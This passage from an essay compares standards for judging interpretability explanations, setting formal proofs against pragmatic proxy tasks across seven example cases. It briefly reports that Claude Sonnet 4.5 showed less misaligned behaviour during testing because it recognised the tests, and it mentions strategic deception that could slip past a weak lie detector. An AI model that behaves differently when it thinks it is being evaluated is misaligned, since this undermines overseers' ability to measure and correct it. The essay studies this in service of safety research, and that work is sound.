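The team wrote two versions of the rule for the neurons. In the simple version, a neuron switches on if any choice from a certain set satisfies the problem. The other version uses decision trees, which also allow a satisfying choice to make a neuron less active, as sometimes happens in the real model. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence:

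| Share of problems with an error | Simple rule | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on/off pattern across the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer differs from the model's | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple rule predicts the model's answers better but its internal state much worse. A researcher who looked only at outputs would therefore choose the less accurate account of the mechanism. Causal scrubbing could lead to the same mistake, since it never directly compares the explanation's intermediate values with the network's.

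The axioms leave the researcher a lot of freedom to choose the translations. A neuron counted as "on" if its activation was above 0.5, but the team translated "on" back into an activation of 2. Without this boost, replacing the activations changed up to 24.9% of the model's answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple rule. So the strength of a neuron's response matters, but the explanation doesn't include it.

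The team also applied the axioms to a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition. The explanation matched the network perfectly when the team treated internal values as equal if those values had the same effect on later steps. When the team instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. Treating values with the same effects as equal is defensible, but a tolerance fixed in advance is supposed to settle that sort of decision.

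Palumbo and colleagues agree that an explanation would ideally match the network on every input, but call this requirement "much too strong in practice". They instead estimate ε from test inputs, which takes little computation and makes the result statistical. They also leave open how to judge whether a program is simple enough for people to understand, because they consider this subjective.

### The seven cases side by side

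| Requirement | Exact adder | GPT-2 names | Parentheses | Largest number | Images | Quotation marks | OR adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable specification | Yes | Stated, but not part of the score | Used only to group inputs | For the task, not the mechanism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Declared domain | All permitted inputs | Sentence templates | Random strings | All sequences | Near three images | 1,280 prompts | All inputs |
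| Tolerance fixed in advance | Zero | No | No | No, returns a bound | Yes, but loose | Zero, for two tokens | Yes |
| Proof or counterexample | Yes | No | No | Proof for part of the domain | Yes, barring timeouts | Yes | Yes, for the worst error |
| Internal correspondence | Not needed | Tested head by head | Tested on average | Not tested directly | No | Program installed in one head | Not needed |
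| Outside the circuit | Nothing | Known omissions | Tested on average | Worst case assumed | Zero or near-normal values | Large bypass | Nothing |
| Simpler than the network | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes barely | Partly | Not needed |
| Chain to the running model | Independent tools available | No proof to carry over | No proof to carry over | Rounding left open | Rounding left open | Rounding left open | Independent tools available |

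Among the neural cases, the experiments on names and parentheses reveal the most about individual steps, but they include no proof. The proofs about images and finding the largest number reveal little about how each step works. Somani provides both a program and a proof, but only for a model he rebuilt and a list of prompts he could have tested by running them. The 2-SAT study would do well on the executable specification and internal correspondence but fail on proof.

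### Is this the right standard?

Gross and colleagues, like others who favor proofs, want a measure of understanding with a definite meaning, which a proved accuracy bound has and a causal scrubbing score lacks. The Alignment Research Center replies that worst-case proof is too demanding a standard, and Shlegeris doubts that faithful explanations of realistic models will ever exist.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar complaint about scores but drew a different conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. In hindsight, the team didn't know how small the reconstruction error needed to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do. It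 now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for some goal in AI safety.

The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a vector linked to this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had no circuit, specification or proof, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

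This is a strong argument for the pragmatic approach, since a chip-style standard would have delayed a useful finding for no obvious benefit. But the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% isn't an upper limit on the model's misaligned behavior. Setting such a limit, or claiming that a model never does a certain thing, requires evidence about a whole domain, which success on a task doesn't provide. The team accepts that proxies can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

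The two sides have more in common than this suggests. The DeepMind team counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, so it would presumably accept the prediction of failure on long lists that Gao and colleagues made from their circuit. The two sides disagree more deeply about which models to study. The team holds work on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard because these models may have quirks that don't generalize, but most of the neural proofs in the table are about models at least as small and artificial.

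Pragmatists work in different ways. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end, but not particularly helpful while he is still exploring. A commenter on the post objected that nobody can predict what uses a fundamental discovery will have, and that researchers who insist on practical use may never make such a discovery. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from several of the laboratories involved, describe the field's purpose as reaching concrete scientific and engineering goals, which is compatible with both approaches.

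Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers, including his own team with its work on sparse models, have made plenty of progress toward simple and rigorously faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that networks are far more readable than most researchers had thought. In 2023 he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates, based on a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is about 90%, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

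Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's suggestion that a whole network may be easier to understand than selected parts of it, because each explained neuron narrows the possible explanations of the others. If Cammarata is right, this would help with the parts outside the circuit, which remain a problem in most of the neural cases.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture this way. A neuron that detects pointed objects might also contribute to something harmful when active together with another neuron. He considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis.

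A label like "pointed objects" doesn't yet meet the requirements above for a specification, because nobody can run it and compare its output with the neuron's. Cammarata also allows a neuron with one main function to have small related offshoots, without stating how small they must be. Any counterexample to the label would probably be among these offshoots.
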